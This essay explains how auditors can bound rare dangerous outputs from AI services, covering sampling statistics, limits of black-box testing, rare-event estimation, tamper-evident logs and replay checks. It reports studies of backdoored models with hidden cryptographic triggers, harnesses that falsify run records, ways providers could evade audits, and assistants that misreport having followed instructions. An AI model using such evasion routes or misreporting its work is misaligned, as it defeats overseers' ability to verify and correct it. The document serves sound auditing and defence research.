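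Collecting 72 realistic cases is hard. At a rate of one in a million, the auditor would need about 72 million random interactions to be read, by the same readers whose sensitivity is in doubt. In practice the cases would come from specialists who write them or from earlier detections, and both kinds may be easier to recognise than the cases the readers miss. If the test cases are all in English, the result is also weak evidence of how well the readers would detect a recipe in a language none of them know. The same correction applies to AI readers, whose error rates researchers have measured in experiments.

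False alarms distort the estimate in the other direction. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives a standard correction for both kinds of error. If f is the false alarm rate,

estimated rate = (share flagged − f) / (s − f).

For rare events, a small error in the false alarm rate f can greatly distort the corrected estimate. If sensitivity is 90 percent and the auditor believes f is 0.1 percent when it is really 0.101 percent, the formula gives 12 dangerous interactions per million instead of the true figure of one. The practical remedy is for specialists to reread everything that the first readers flagged.

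### Reading what a classifier flags

A classifier can help readers find dangerous interactions by narrowing down what they read. Suppose the provider's classifier flags 90 percent of dangerous interactions and one in 1,000 harmless ones. It would flag about a million interactions in the month. One person would need 25 years to read them all and would find 900 of the 1,000 dangerous ones, whereas a random sample of a million interactions would contain one on average.

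Flagging helps much less with certifying the unflagged interactions. There are about 999 million of them, of which 100 are dangerous, or one in ten million. To show that the rate of dangerous interactions among them is below one in ten million, the auditor needs to read a random sample of 3/0.0000001 = 30 million and find none dangerous, which would take 750 years. In this month, a sample that large would contain about three dangerous interactions on average, so it would probably include at least one.

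More generally, showing that fewer than M dangerous interactions remain among U unflagged ones takes about 3U/M reads. The classifier's quality doesn't appear in this formula. A better classifier leaves fewer dangerous interactions behind, but confirming the smaller number takes more reading. The classifier reduces the work only if it reduces U. For example, if under the agreed rule no reply shorter than twenty words can be dangerous, and half of all replies are that short, software can set those aside without error and halve the auditor's reads.

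The auditor could instead rely on the classifier's measured sensitivity. If the classifier catches 90 percent of dangerous cases and readers confirm 900 among those it flagged, there were probably about 1,000 in total, of which it missed about 100. This requires no further reading, but the sensitivity has to be measured on dangerous cases that somebody found without the classifier. Otherwise the test leaves out the cases that the classifier can't detect.

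As a compromise, the auditor can sample at different rates, such as one in ten interactions with middling risk scores and one in 1,000 with low scores. Each dangerous interaction found in the first group then counts as 10 and each one in the second as 1,000, which gives the right total on average. Most of the uncertainty still comes from the low-scoring group. If that group has 900 million interactions and the auditor reads 900,000 of them without finding a dangerous one, up to 3,000 could remain.

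### Stopping early and changing direction

All these calculations assume that the auditor fixes the sample size in advance. Real auditors look at results as they arrive, and may stop when the evidence seems sufficient or continue when it's disappointing. An auditor who repeats an ordinary statistical test after every observation will eventually get a "significant" result if they keep sampling, even if there is nothing to find.

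Anytime-valid tests solve this by treating the audit as a series of bets. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against the hypothesis that the rate is one in 100,000 or higher. The odds are set so that the stake doesn't grow on average if the hypothesis is true. In that case, by Ville's inequality, the probability that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent. The auditor can therefore check the stake after every read, and can stop and reject the hypothesis as soon as the stake reaches 20.

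For example, the auditor can bet that the rate is one in a million. Each clean interaction then multiplies the stake by 0.999999/0.99999, or about 1.000009, and each dangerous one divides it by 10. The stake reaches 20 after about 333,000 clean reads, compared with 300,000 for the fixed plan. In return for the extra 33,000 reads, the auditor doesn't have to choose a plan in advance. If the auditor finds a dangerous interaction before the stake reaches 20, the audit can continue, but it needs about 256,000 additional clean reads.

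*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) also lets the auditor decide after each result which kind of case to examine next. Because the auditor deliberately seeks out difficult cases, the results can't support conclusions about the average rate. The test instead checks whether the system performs below a set threshold on any sizeable group of inputs. It can fail a system as soon as the stake against it is large enough, but passing one takes longer. The auditor has to set a budget of m cases in advance, and the paper proves that no valid test can pass a system before the m-th case with a probability higher than the test's permitted error rate.

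Even then, a pass means only that this auditor's search did not find a failing group. It rules out such a group only if the search strategy would eventually have found one. In simulations, the researchers degraded a system's performance on the chemistry questions in a science question set. An auditor who knew where the fault was could prove it with 15 to 25 answers. Auditors who followed fixed sampling plans frequently passed the faulty system. These passes were statistically correct but easy to misread as a finding that the system worked.

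The method also did well on a real program that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The auditing software learned to focus on the categories with the most errors. But in both experiments, a failing group had to make up at least 5 percent of all inputs. In the running example, 5 percent is 50 million interactions, or 50,000 times the number of dangerous ones.

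Auditors who already know some of a system's failures can use another anytime-valid method to bound the probability of a new kind. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound on that probability, which testers can update after each input until it falls below their threshold. The bound depends on the failures seen so far. No useful bound could hold for every system regardless of the test results, because the unseen failures might be spread over an enormous number of individually rare kinds. The bound applies to inputs drawn independently from the test distribution, so it does not cover users whose inputs follow a different distribution.

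### From last month's log to next month's behaviour

If perfect readers went through all one billion of September's interactions and found nothing dangerous, they would prove that K = 0 for September. They would not prove the same for October, even if its interactions come from the same source. For October, the rule of three would give a bound of three in a billion, which still allows about three dangerous interactions a month.

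*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) lists four conditions for a guarantee of this kind about an AI judge of model outputs. The model's weights, the way it selects words, its standing instructions and the distribution of prompts must all stay the same between certification and use. A provider controls the first three, but users determine the prompts, and those with harmful aims have a reason to change theirs once the old ones stop working.

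Pre-release tests need a similar assumption, and Srivastava calculates what happens when it fails. His paper gives the example of a driverless car whose tests included little snow and whose owner lives where it snows on nearly every trip. Suppose that an input which triggers bad behaviour has probability ε in testing and at least δ in use. Consider a safe model and an unsafe one that respond identically except to triggers. All m random tests miss the triggers with probability (1 − ε)^m, and the tester then has the same evidence about both models. Whatever method the tester uses, the expected error in the estimated risk, for at least one of the two models, is at least

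(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m,

where L is how much worse the average outcome is on triggers than on other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

If ε is one in a million, δ is one in 100, L is 1 and there are 100,000 tests, the error is at least 0.23 percentage points. The true risk is zero for the safe model and 1 percent for the unsafe one, but the tests would almost certainly show no failures for either.

For a tester who chooses the inputs, Srivastava scatters the triggers at random over all possible inputs, so every query hits one with probability ε however the tester picks it. The resulting bound is (εL/4) × (1 − mε). It is much weaker, less than one in four million in the example, because randomly scattered triggers are no more common in use than in testing.

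Restoring the large gap against such a tester requires cryptography. The model can recognise triggers with a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Someone with the key can then produce triggers at will, while a tester with neither the key nor access to the function can't find any in a realistic amount of time. This result relies on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions.

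These are worst-case results about models built to defeat the tester. The paper states that they do not imply that ordinary trained models behave this way, and its main bounds assume that the unsafe model shows no sign of being unsafe on other inputs. But the results are a strong argument for auditing logs as well as testing models. If one input in 100 is a trigger in actual use, a random sample of about 300 logged interactions has a 95 percent chance of including at least one. The auditor can then see the harmful reply, though only after a user has received it.

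### Risks too rare to sample

Auditors with access to the model can generate new outputs as well as read old ones. In *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) do this to bound the risk of harmful replies in multi-turn conversations. They build a network that links similar questions from a benchmark of harmful requests, then draw random conversations from it. They use a judge model to decide whether any reply gives away the harmful information, and a standard formula to turn the counts into a 95 percent interval.

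In one version the questions are unrelated, in another each question resembles the one before, and in a third the simulated user moves closer to the harmful goal after an answer and backs off after a refusal. The lower bound reached 70 percent for the worst model. Claude Sonnet 4 and Nova Premier were the safest models tested, and Mistral Large and DeepSeek-R1 were among the riskiest. The guarantee covers conversations drawn from the network, most of which no ordinary user would have. Auditors therefore can't convert it into a number of dangerous interactions per month without knowing how often real users hold such conversations.

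In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) narrow the question to one fixed prompt. A language model writes a reply one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the possible replies form a tree. A reply's probability is the product of the token probabilities along its branch. The researchers' program searches for harmful branches and adds up their probabilities. The true probability of harm can't be lower than this sum, however much of the tree remains unexplored.

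For one prompt and a small Llama model, with a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful replies and put the probability of one between zero and around 4 or 5 percent. The tree search proved that the probability was at least 0.0000006 in the best case. This lower bound has no confidence level attached. It can refute a claim that harm is impossible or less likely than the bound, but it can't certify that harm is rare. It also depends on the rule for recognising harm, which in most of the experiments was a short list of words.

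Importance sampling, by contrast, estimates the probability itself. The tester draws outputs from an altered model that misbehaves more often, then weights each output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If a tenth of the altered model's outputs are harmful and each of those is 100,000 times less likely under the original, the original's rate of harmful outputs is one in a million. Angell and colleagues use a version of this method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), comparing estimates from 500 samples with direct estimates from 10,000.

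*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that the estimate can collapse if the original model fails in ways that the altered one rarely does, even when the altered model produces plenty of harmful outputs. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids the altered model. Its method samples from the original and repeatedly shifts effort towards unfinished replies that seem likely to lead to the rare event. The first two methods estimate the risk for a given prompt, so an auditor would still need to know which prompts users send and how often.

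Low-probability estimation instead starts from a model, a distribution of inputs and a precise definition of the bad event. Wu and Hilton define the task in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) as estimating the event's probability when it is too small to measure by sampling. Researchers hope to do this by examining the model's internal workings. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. A tester may not be able to forge a convincing document from 2032, but could specify a wide range of possible documents and look inside the model for a mechanism that some of them would activate.

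The experiments so far are much simpler. The models had one to four layers, the inputs consisted of independently drawn tokens, and the "catastrophe" was the model ranking a particular token, such as "tree", as the most likely next one. The methods could use about as much computing as 100,000 runs of the model, and had to estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The researchers knew the true values because they had also run each model billions of times.

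The best method based on internal activations splits the model's final internal state into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, so n runs give n² artificial states. This assumes the two parts vary independently, which is only approximately true. The method did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, which treats the model more or less as a black box.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) presents a newer method that breaks the rare event into a series of more common steps. If the model's internal state has a one-in-ten chance of passing each of six successive thresholds, given that it passed the previous ones, its chance of passing all six is one in a million. On the same small models, this method was usually the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. The recombination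 method did better when underestimates counted for much more, because it tends to overestimate. An auditor looking for catastrophes would probably prefer that bias. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest events, which is the most misleading answer an audit could get.

All these methods produce estimates for the chosen input distribution, without a guaranteed upper bound. Estimating rare events without sampling is at an even earlier stage. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) demonstrates a method that outperforms sampling, but on simple, untrained networks with random weights.

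## Records that are incomplete or written by the audited party

An auditor cannot sample an interaction that was never logged, and may not be able to tell from the log that anything is missing. The provider usually writes the log, so it has the opportunity to leave things out and sometimes a motive. Faulty software can also leave things out by accident.

### Two histories with the same records

Zhao and colleagues analyse this problem with a simple model. The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records and may sign them. It may leave out actions, but it never records one it did not take. Independent writers, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party can't alter their records. An auditor applies a fixed rule to all these records to classify a claim as supported, contradicted or undecidable.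 The rule is sound if it never classifies a false claim as supported or a true claim as contradicted.

If two possible histories of the same month would leave identical records, but the claim is true in one and false in the other, no definite verdict can be right in both. A sound rule therefore has to return "undecidable", as with two logs that share a digest.

If an auditor has only the agent's own log, no sound rule can support the claim that a person approved every email the agent sent, however many clean entries the log contains. Even if the claim is true, the log would look the same if the agent had also sent an unapproved email and left it out, and the claim would then be false. Adding independent records doesn't help if that email could have gone out by a route they don't cover.

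The approvals need an independent record too. If only the agent's log shows that someone approved an email, there is another possible history in which nobody did. (The model rules out invented actions by the agent, but not invented approvals.)

An auditor who has a complete, independent list of approvals can refute the claim that the agent sends only approved emails by finding one email with no matching approval, even if most of the agent's other records are missing. To support the claim, the auditor needs records that would have shown any violation.

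These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. For example, a gateway settles the matter only if no email can bypass it. The assumption that the audited party never invents an action is generous, but dropping it would not help the auditor. More histories would then be consistent with the same records, so any undecidable claim would stay undecidable.

### The email case

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the verdicts with their case of the agent that emails documents. They made up its records for teaching and did not run an agent. The firm's policy requires a signed-in person to approve each external email with an attachment before the agent sends it, and the approval must name the recipient and the attachment's hash. The agent writes its own log, an authorisation server records approvals, and the mail gateway records deliveries.

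At first the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It shows that the agent can email any address and that the software includes an approval step. The auditor cannot tell from it whether the claim about March is true, because a configuration does not record emails.

The auditor then receives the three logs. For one email, the server recorded an approval at 10:02:11 and the gateway recorded the delivery at 10:02:15, with the same recipient and attachment hash. That email complied with the policy. But the claim covers the whole month, so the auditor would have to match every other delivery in the same way.

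The server's complete log has no approval for the email to the press address, so the email contradicts the claim. The agent's log does contain a confirmation of it from the agent's chat window, under a user's name. But the agent's own software wrote that entry, so it shows only that the chat window registered a confirmation under that account.

The auditor cannot determine whether the fourth email in the gateway's log is a second violation. The server has no approval for it, but the policy covers only emails that the agent sent. This email is missing from the agent's signed log, and the agent may share its account with a person who could have sent it. The auditor could settle the question if the gateway also recorded which program sent each message.

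The signature on the agent's log can't rule out deletion, because nobody outside the firm holds a copy of the chain's latest hash. The firm could have deleted the entry, recomputed every later hash and signed the log again.

### Valid signatures on false records

An outside party could prevent that kind of rewriting by regularly storing the latest hash, but the log could still be incomplete. If the agent never records a violation, the remaining entries still chain together correctly, the signatures are valid, and the outside party's hash matches. Zhao and colleagues conclude that none of these measures can justify a verdict of "supported" when an unrecorded violation is possible.

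In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied harnesses, the programs that pass messages between a model and its tools and also write the record of each run. They added a hash chain to the record of a coding harness called aider, then altered aider so that it wrote false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's first reply, and in another 14 it added a paragraph that the model never wrote, claiming that every test had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because it covered whatever aider had written. A log kept outside the harness exposed the false record in all 28.

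The researchers also found omissions that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, another coding harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. If a model sends more, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 28 runs with the model GPT-5.5, the saved records lacked 37 of the 412 tool calls that the model had sent. SWE-agent hadn't carried out the rejected calls, but an auditor who wanted to know what the model had attempted would have missed them. Of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

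Dai and colleagues then looked for better records in the source code of 16 agent frameworks. None keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Language models read the code and had to quote the file and line behind each verdict. Models from two vendors agreed on 15 of the 16 frameworks. People rechecked some of the models' other verdicts but not these. The survey covered only public source code, not closed products.

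### Can a careful reader notice?

Dai and colleagues tested whether an auditor could spot a doctored record by reading it closely. They altered 115 records by removing, changing or adding a single message in each, and refined the alterations until a Claude model that saw both versions side by side could not reliably pick the altered one. Three language models and a panel of people then read the records one at a time.

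| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five of the unaltered records. Missing replies were especially hard to notice. When the researchers asked whether aider's records were faithful, Claude called 7 of the 14 with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 unaltered ones. Claude flagged the invented paragraph in all 14 runs. But when the researchers asked only what had happened, Claude quoted that paragraph as the agent's own report all 14 times.

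The models also overrated their evidence. For each passage they cited, they had to state whether anything besides the agent's own words supported it. They reported such support 18 to 55 percentage points more often than a mechanical check found it.

An auditor who receives only the agent's replies, and no record of its tool calls, has even less evidence. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026), a single-author preprint, describes assistants that promise to open each file individually and then process all of them with one command. Six older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, each had ten sessions with a default prompt and 50 files. They never read the files individually, although at least 90 percent of their replies claimed that they had followed the procedure. This result depends heavily on the prompt's wording. The preprint gives the default prompt as "check these files", and when the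 prompt explicitly banned batch reading, four of the six models read at least 90 percent of the files individually.

In a preprint, Shin asked volunteers to judge from the text of 29 cases whether the model had complied. The nine who saw only text agreed with one another barely more often than chance, and by majority vote they recognised none of the 15 compliant cases. They weren't experts, so trained auditors might do better. In data that Shin calls preliminary, six language models averaged 40 to 53 percent correct and reached 60 percent at best. Shin compares these scores with 33 percent for random guessing among three answers, but always answering "compliant" would have scored 52 percent, so the text gave these judges at most a weak signal. A fixed program that read the tool-call logs was right at least 95 percent of the time.

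The experiment supports the advice to collect tool-call logs. The preprint goes further and claims to prove that the gap between promise and behaviour is "undetectable from text alone", for any person or model, now or in future. Its argument uses the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory. Let y be the text, b the agent's behaviour and f(y) a reader's verdict. Then

I(b; f(y)) ≤ I(b; y),

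where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In words, no way of reading the text can extract more information about the behaviour than the text contains. The inequality doesn't tell us how much that is.

For example, let b be 1 if the agent followed the instruction and 0 if it didn't, and suppose half of all agents follow it. Suppose also 90 percent of the agents that read every file quote a line from each one, compared with 10 percent of the others. A reader who goes by the quotations is right 90 percent of the time, and the inequality still holds.

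Shin's proof gets from "limited" to "undetectable" by using only b − E[b|y], the part of the behaviour that remains after subtracting the best estimate based on the text, and assuming that this remainder is statistically independent of the text. In the example, the remainder is 0.1 or −0.9 when the quotations are present and 0.9 or −0.1 when they are absent, so it depends on the text. With a yes/no outcome, the assumption holds only if the text determines the outcome completely or gives no information about it. The proof therefore assumes most of what it is meant to show. Whether text reveals an agent's behaviour is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies by task.

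Shin also treats the tool-call log as independent evidence because the model doesn't write it. That is reasonable if the auditor doubts only the model, but the log belongs to the company that runs the model, so it isn't independent evidence about that company. SWE-agent's missing calls show that such logs can also have gaps even when nobody intends to deceive.

### A record from a second writer

The outside log in Dai and colleagues' experiments records activity at two points that the harness can't avoid. A relay between the harness and the model copies every request and reply. A separate monitor logs each program the harness starts, the program's exit code (a number that indicates success or failure) and each file that changes. The harness can't write to this log, and in the strictest tests the researchers also cut off every network route except the relay.

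Software then compares the two records. A message that appears only in the outside log was omitted from the harness's record, and one that appears only in the harness's record was invented or rewritten. The comparison needs a short list of exceptions for text that the harness legitimately writes itself. On 115 altered records that the researchers hadn't used to write the matching rules, the software caught 109 alterations. But with only the exceptions they had listed beforehand, it also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records as containing invented text. After they added more exceptions, it flagged one.

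The researchers had already seen those records, so they ran a cleaner test, fixing every rule in advance and collecting 84 new runs with a different model. The software caught 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly reported invented text in none of the 84 unaltered records. Under the same rules, it also raised no false alarms on 56 unaltered records from two more harnesses. By the rule of three, zero false alarms in 140 records is still compatible with a false alarm rate of about 2 percent. At that rate, a service with a million agent runs could face up to roughly 20,000 false alarms each month. The runs also lasted at most seven minutes each and repeated the same 14 tasks.

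To test whether someone who knew the rules could cheat, the researchers gave a language model the rules and the outside log and asked it to add one undetectable falsehood to each of 100 records, in two rounds of 50. All 65 attempts that used new text failed. The other 35 repeated a sentence that the model under audit had written, and all of them passed because the software checked only whether a sentence appeared somewhere in the outside log. A one-line repair after the first round stopped all 50 attempts in the second, but it also caused false alarms on 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness.

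A harness can also feed the model false information. In one test, the researchers' code changed the output of failing software tests to "passed" before it reached either the model or the record. The copied messages and the harness's record then contained the same false result, so comparing them revealed nothing. The exit codes revealed the change in all 11 runs where it occurred, and raised no alarm in 14 runs without altered output. However, an exit code doesn't record the output's text, so if a harness alters the text of the final tool output, which never goes back to the model, the outside log may not reveal the change.

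All this assumes that whoever runs the outside log is honest. To check this, Dai and colleagues obtained the model company's own copies of the 708 model calls from the 84 runs, and every copy matched the outside log exactly. This check works when one firm runs the agent and another supplies the model. When the model company is the one being audited, its copies are the records in doubt. In that case, business customers could keep logs of their own traffic with the model, or someone outside the company could record what passes through its network.

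The outside log must also hold at least 1.08 times as much data as the record it checks, and it took up 2.78 times as much as the researchers stored it. For the running example that would be 4.3 to 11 terabytes, so this second record is not a digest.

Some claims can be supported without a complete log. Suppose an independent counter shows that the service answered one billion requests in September, but the provider's log has 2,000 fewer entries. All 2,000 missing interactions could be dangerous, so the auditor cannot tell whether any dangerous output occurred, even if the log contains none. The auditor can still support the claim that fewer than one interaction in 100,000 was dangerous, which allows up to 9,999 dangerous interactions, by showing that the log contains fewer than 8,000. This takes a random sample of about 375,000 logged interactions with no dangerous ones among them, compared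 with 300,000 if the log were complete.

A count is enough only if nobody invents entries. A provider that replaced 2,000 dangerous interactions with 2,000 harmless ones would leave the total unchanged. To detect the swap, the independent writer has to keep something that depends on the content of each interaction, such as a 32-byte hash. This works if both sides store the text in exactly the same format. For a billion interactions, the hashes take up 32 gigabytes, less than 1 percent of the full log.

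## Fingerprints and random challenges

The provider can compress those 32 gigabytes of hashes into a single 32-byte value and still prove later that any particular entry belonged to the log. It keeps the full log and publishes only this value. The auditor then picks entries at random, and the provider has to hand them over exactly as they were when it published the value.

The limits on short digests don't apply here, because the published 32-byte value doesn't have to contain any answers. The auditor names the entries it wants and the provider answers from the full log, as in the version of INDEX where Bob speaks first. The auditor can then use the value to check that the provider hasn't changed those entries since publishing it.

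### From a billion hashes to one

A Merkle tree makes this possible. The provider hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one hash, the root, is left. With a billion entries this takes 30 rounds, because each round halves the number of hashes.

Suppose a log has eight entries and the auditor asks for entry 3. The provider sends the entry, the hash of entry 4, the joint hash of entries 1 and 2, and the joint hash of entries 5 to 8. The auditor hashes entry 3, combines the result with each of the other hashes in turn, and compares the final value with the published root. If the provider has moved a comma in entry 3, the two values differ. To hide the change, the provider would have to find a different text with the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to do that for modern hash functions.

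An opening needs one hash per round, so in a log of a billion entries it contains 30 hashes, or about 1 kilobyte. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, built a log of this kind for AI agents on personal computers and measured openings of 448 bytes, or 14 hashes, at 10,000 entries. In a simple chain, the auditor would have to recompute every link after the chosen entry, up to a billion of them.

These techniques are much older than language models. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces linked hashes back to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents. It also describes Certificate Transparency as an internet-scale use of Merkle trees to log the certificates that identify websites.

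*Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) proves that a signed record made of hashes can't be valid for two different events unless someone finds two inputs with the same hash. This holds even if the provider is dishonest, since the proof relies only on the hash function. Kao also proves that a forger without the signing key can't produce a valid record of an event the system never processed. But the provider has the key, so it can sign a record of an interaction that never happened.

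The cryptography takes little computation. In *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, Beshane (2026) measured a prototype that logs an AI service's decisions to allow or block requests. On an Apple M4 Pro, the prototype built and signed a tree of 100,000 records in 97 milliseconds. A billion records would take about 16 minutes at that rate. Three million openings from the running example would come to about 15 gigabytes, including 12 gigabytes of interactions. The auditor's computer could check all the hashes in well under a minute, but people would still have to read the interactions.

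### What the root reveals

An auditor who holds only the root hash of September's logs can't tell whether the month was harmless or included 1,000 nerve-agent recipes, and can't search the logs for a word or a topic.

Individual hashes can leak short texts, however, because an auditor can guess a text, hash it and compare. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate this risk for services that send replies one token at a time. A model has about 200,000 possible tokens, so if each packet contains one token in a predictable format, an auditor can hash all the possibilities in advance and look up each packet's hash. If only about 1,000 tokens are plausible at each step, a single Bitcoin-mining chip could work through every sequence of up to six tokens in less than a month. They recommend hashing at least ten tokens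 together.

The provider can also solve the problem with a *salt*, a random number that it hashes together with the entry and reveals only when it opens that entry. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) uses a 256-bit salt for each record, which makes guessing infeasible even if the record is a single word.

### Choosing after the commitment

The auditor must choose the entries after the provider has published the root. A provider that knew the choice beforehand could clean up those entries and leave the rest alone.

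Xia and colleagues designed such a protocol for companies that pay another firm to fine-tune a model. The firm commits to a record of every training step and seals the whole run. The auditor then takes the next value from a public source of random numbers, hashes it together with the final hash of the sealed record, and uses the result to select steps, so neither side can predict or steer the selection. Their prototype instead used random numbers generated locally after the seal. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) applies the same order to individual replies. The provider publishes each reply together with a root for a trace of the model's internal activity, and the verifier picks positions to open only afterwards.

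Without the outside randomness, the selection would depend on the root alone, and the provider could change one salt, compute the new root with about 30 hashes, and see which entries the auditor would now ask for. In the running example, a selection of 3 million entries misses all 1,000 dangerous interactions 5 percent of the time, so the provider would need about 20 attempts on average to find a root that led to a clean audit.

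Everyone also has to see the same root. Beshane notes that a compromised signer can keep two versions of the history and show each to different people. Neither version looks wrong on its own, so the auditor and the provider's customers have to compare roots, or an outside witness has to record them.

### What a clean set of challenges shows

If a fraction f of entries is bad, n random challenges include at least one bad entry with probability

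1 − (1 − f)^n.

A bad entry can be a dangerous interaction that the auditor's readers recognise, or an entry that the provider altered or deleted after publishing the root.

| Share of entries that are bad | 300 challenges | 3,000 challenges | 3 million challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.03% | 0.3% | 95% |
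| 1 in 1 billion (a single entry) | 0.00003% | 0.0003% | 0.3% |

A provider that tampers with one entry in 100 will almost certainly fail an audit of a few thousand challenges, but one that tampers with a single entry is unlikely to be caught even by 3 million. The odds are the same as for any random sample, and a clean result supports the same 3/n bound. The commitment adds proof that the sample came from the log as it stood on the day of publication. Without it, a provider asked for entry 512 could write a harmless one on the spot.

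Like a hash chain, the root can't show that the log was complete. Publishing a root every hour would leave the provider less time to remove entries before publication, but a program could still filter them out as they arrive. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for agents, lists completeness as a non-goal.

### Keeping the originals

The design fails once the provider deletes the originals, because people can use a hash to check a text that somebody produces, but not to recover the text. *Mandato* (2026), a system that logs agents' actions, stores hashes of sensitive values instead of the values, so that the log doesn't accumulate personal data. The operator can disclose a value later only if somebody has kept it elsewhere.

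The auditor therefore has to count as dangerous any entry that the provider can't open. Otherwise a provider could pass the audit by discarding the records of dangerous interactions. The rule also covers accidental losses, so if a disk failure destroys 10,000 of the billion entries, the auditor can no longer support the claim that fewer than one interaction in 100,000 was dangerous.

The parties must also agree on how long the provider keeps the log. Zhang cites the European Union's AI Act, which requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. A provider that deletes its September log at the end of March can't answer a question that arises in April, even though the root is still public.

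Storage itself is affordable. Cankaya and colleagues consider a data centre that has 100,000 GPUs, the processors that run AI models, and sends out 200 million tokens per second, each in its own packet of about 200 bytes. A year of this traffic fills 1,260 petabytes, or 315,000 times the size of the log in the running example. Hard disks to hold it would cost about €22.5 million, which Cankaya and colleagues estimate is under 1 percent of the cost of such a data centre. Their estimate is deliberately pessimistic, and storing several tokens per packet or compressing the text would greatly reduce the cost.

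### Rerunning the computation

An opened entry shows what the provider recorded, which may differ from what the model produced. The auditor can check this by *replaying* the entry, which means running the same model on the same input, with the same random numbers for choosing words, and comparing the output with the log.

Suppose the provider replaced a nerve-agent recipe with a polite refusal before it computed the root. The opening would match, but the replay would produce the recipe. A more careful provider would also replace the user's request, perhaps with a question about gardening, and log the model's real answer to it. The replay would then succeed, because it confirms only that this model gives this output for this input, not that any user sent the input.

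Replay can also produce different text because computers round after each arithmetic operation, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. With four significant digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. But 0.4 + 0.4 is 0.8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,001. The order in which a GPU adds numbers may depend on its type, its software or how many requests it handles at once. The resulting tiny differences can change which word the model chooses when two are almost equally likely, and everything after that word may differ too. An honest provider would then fail a word-for-word comparison.

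*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by measuring how far apart the two computations are. The system is meant to catch providers that save money by running a smaller model or less precise arithmetic than customers pay for, or that bill for more tokens than they used. The provider first commits to the model it claims to run and then, with each reply, to the scores from which it chose each token. The auditor sends requests that look like any other user's and reveals its identity only after the reply arrives. The provider must then prove how far its recorded scores differ from those of the committed model. The proof forces the committed model to follow the same words as the reply, so the two runs can't produce different text.

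Rounding causes many small differences and very few large ones, so the system flags a reply if too many of its tokens show a large difference. It flagged between 1.3 and 10.3 percent of replies computed with cruder arithmetic, depending on the model and the questions, and between 42 and 99 percent of replies from a smaller model. The researchers estimate that it flags fewer than one honest reply in 100,000. They had to extrapolate this figure because they tested only thousands of replies and the system flagged none of the honest ones.

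A check that catches only 1 percent of bad replies is still useful if cheating is common. If a provider cheats on 10 percent of requests, each audited request has a 0.1 × 0.01, or one in 1,000, chance of catching it, so auditing about 3,000 requests gives a 95 percent chance of catching it at least once. This assumes one flag is enough to convict. In their practical proposal, Guo and colleagues audit 3,000 requests a day and tolerate up to three flags to protect honest providers. The same provider then has only about a 35 percent chance of being caught on any one day, but is almost certain to be caught within a month.

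An honest provider loses at most about 1 percent of its speed, but each proof takes 400 to 900 times as long as producing the original reply. The prototype generated its proofs in a trusted execution environment on an ordinary processor, so it still needs trusted hardware, though not trusted GPUs. The provider must also store up to 1 kilobyte of scores per token. At that rate, the scores for a 500-token reply take up over a hundred times as much space as the whole interaction in the running example. The design therefore lets providers delete the scores after a set time if nobody has requested an audit.

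IMMACULATE tests whether users get the model the provider says they get. An auditor needs to know this before applying one model's safety test results to the service the public uses. IMMACULATE can't show how many dangerous interactions took place, because it examines only the auditor's own requests.

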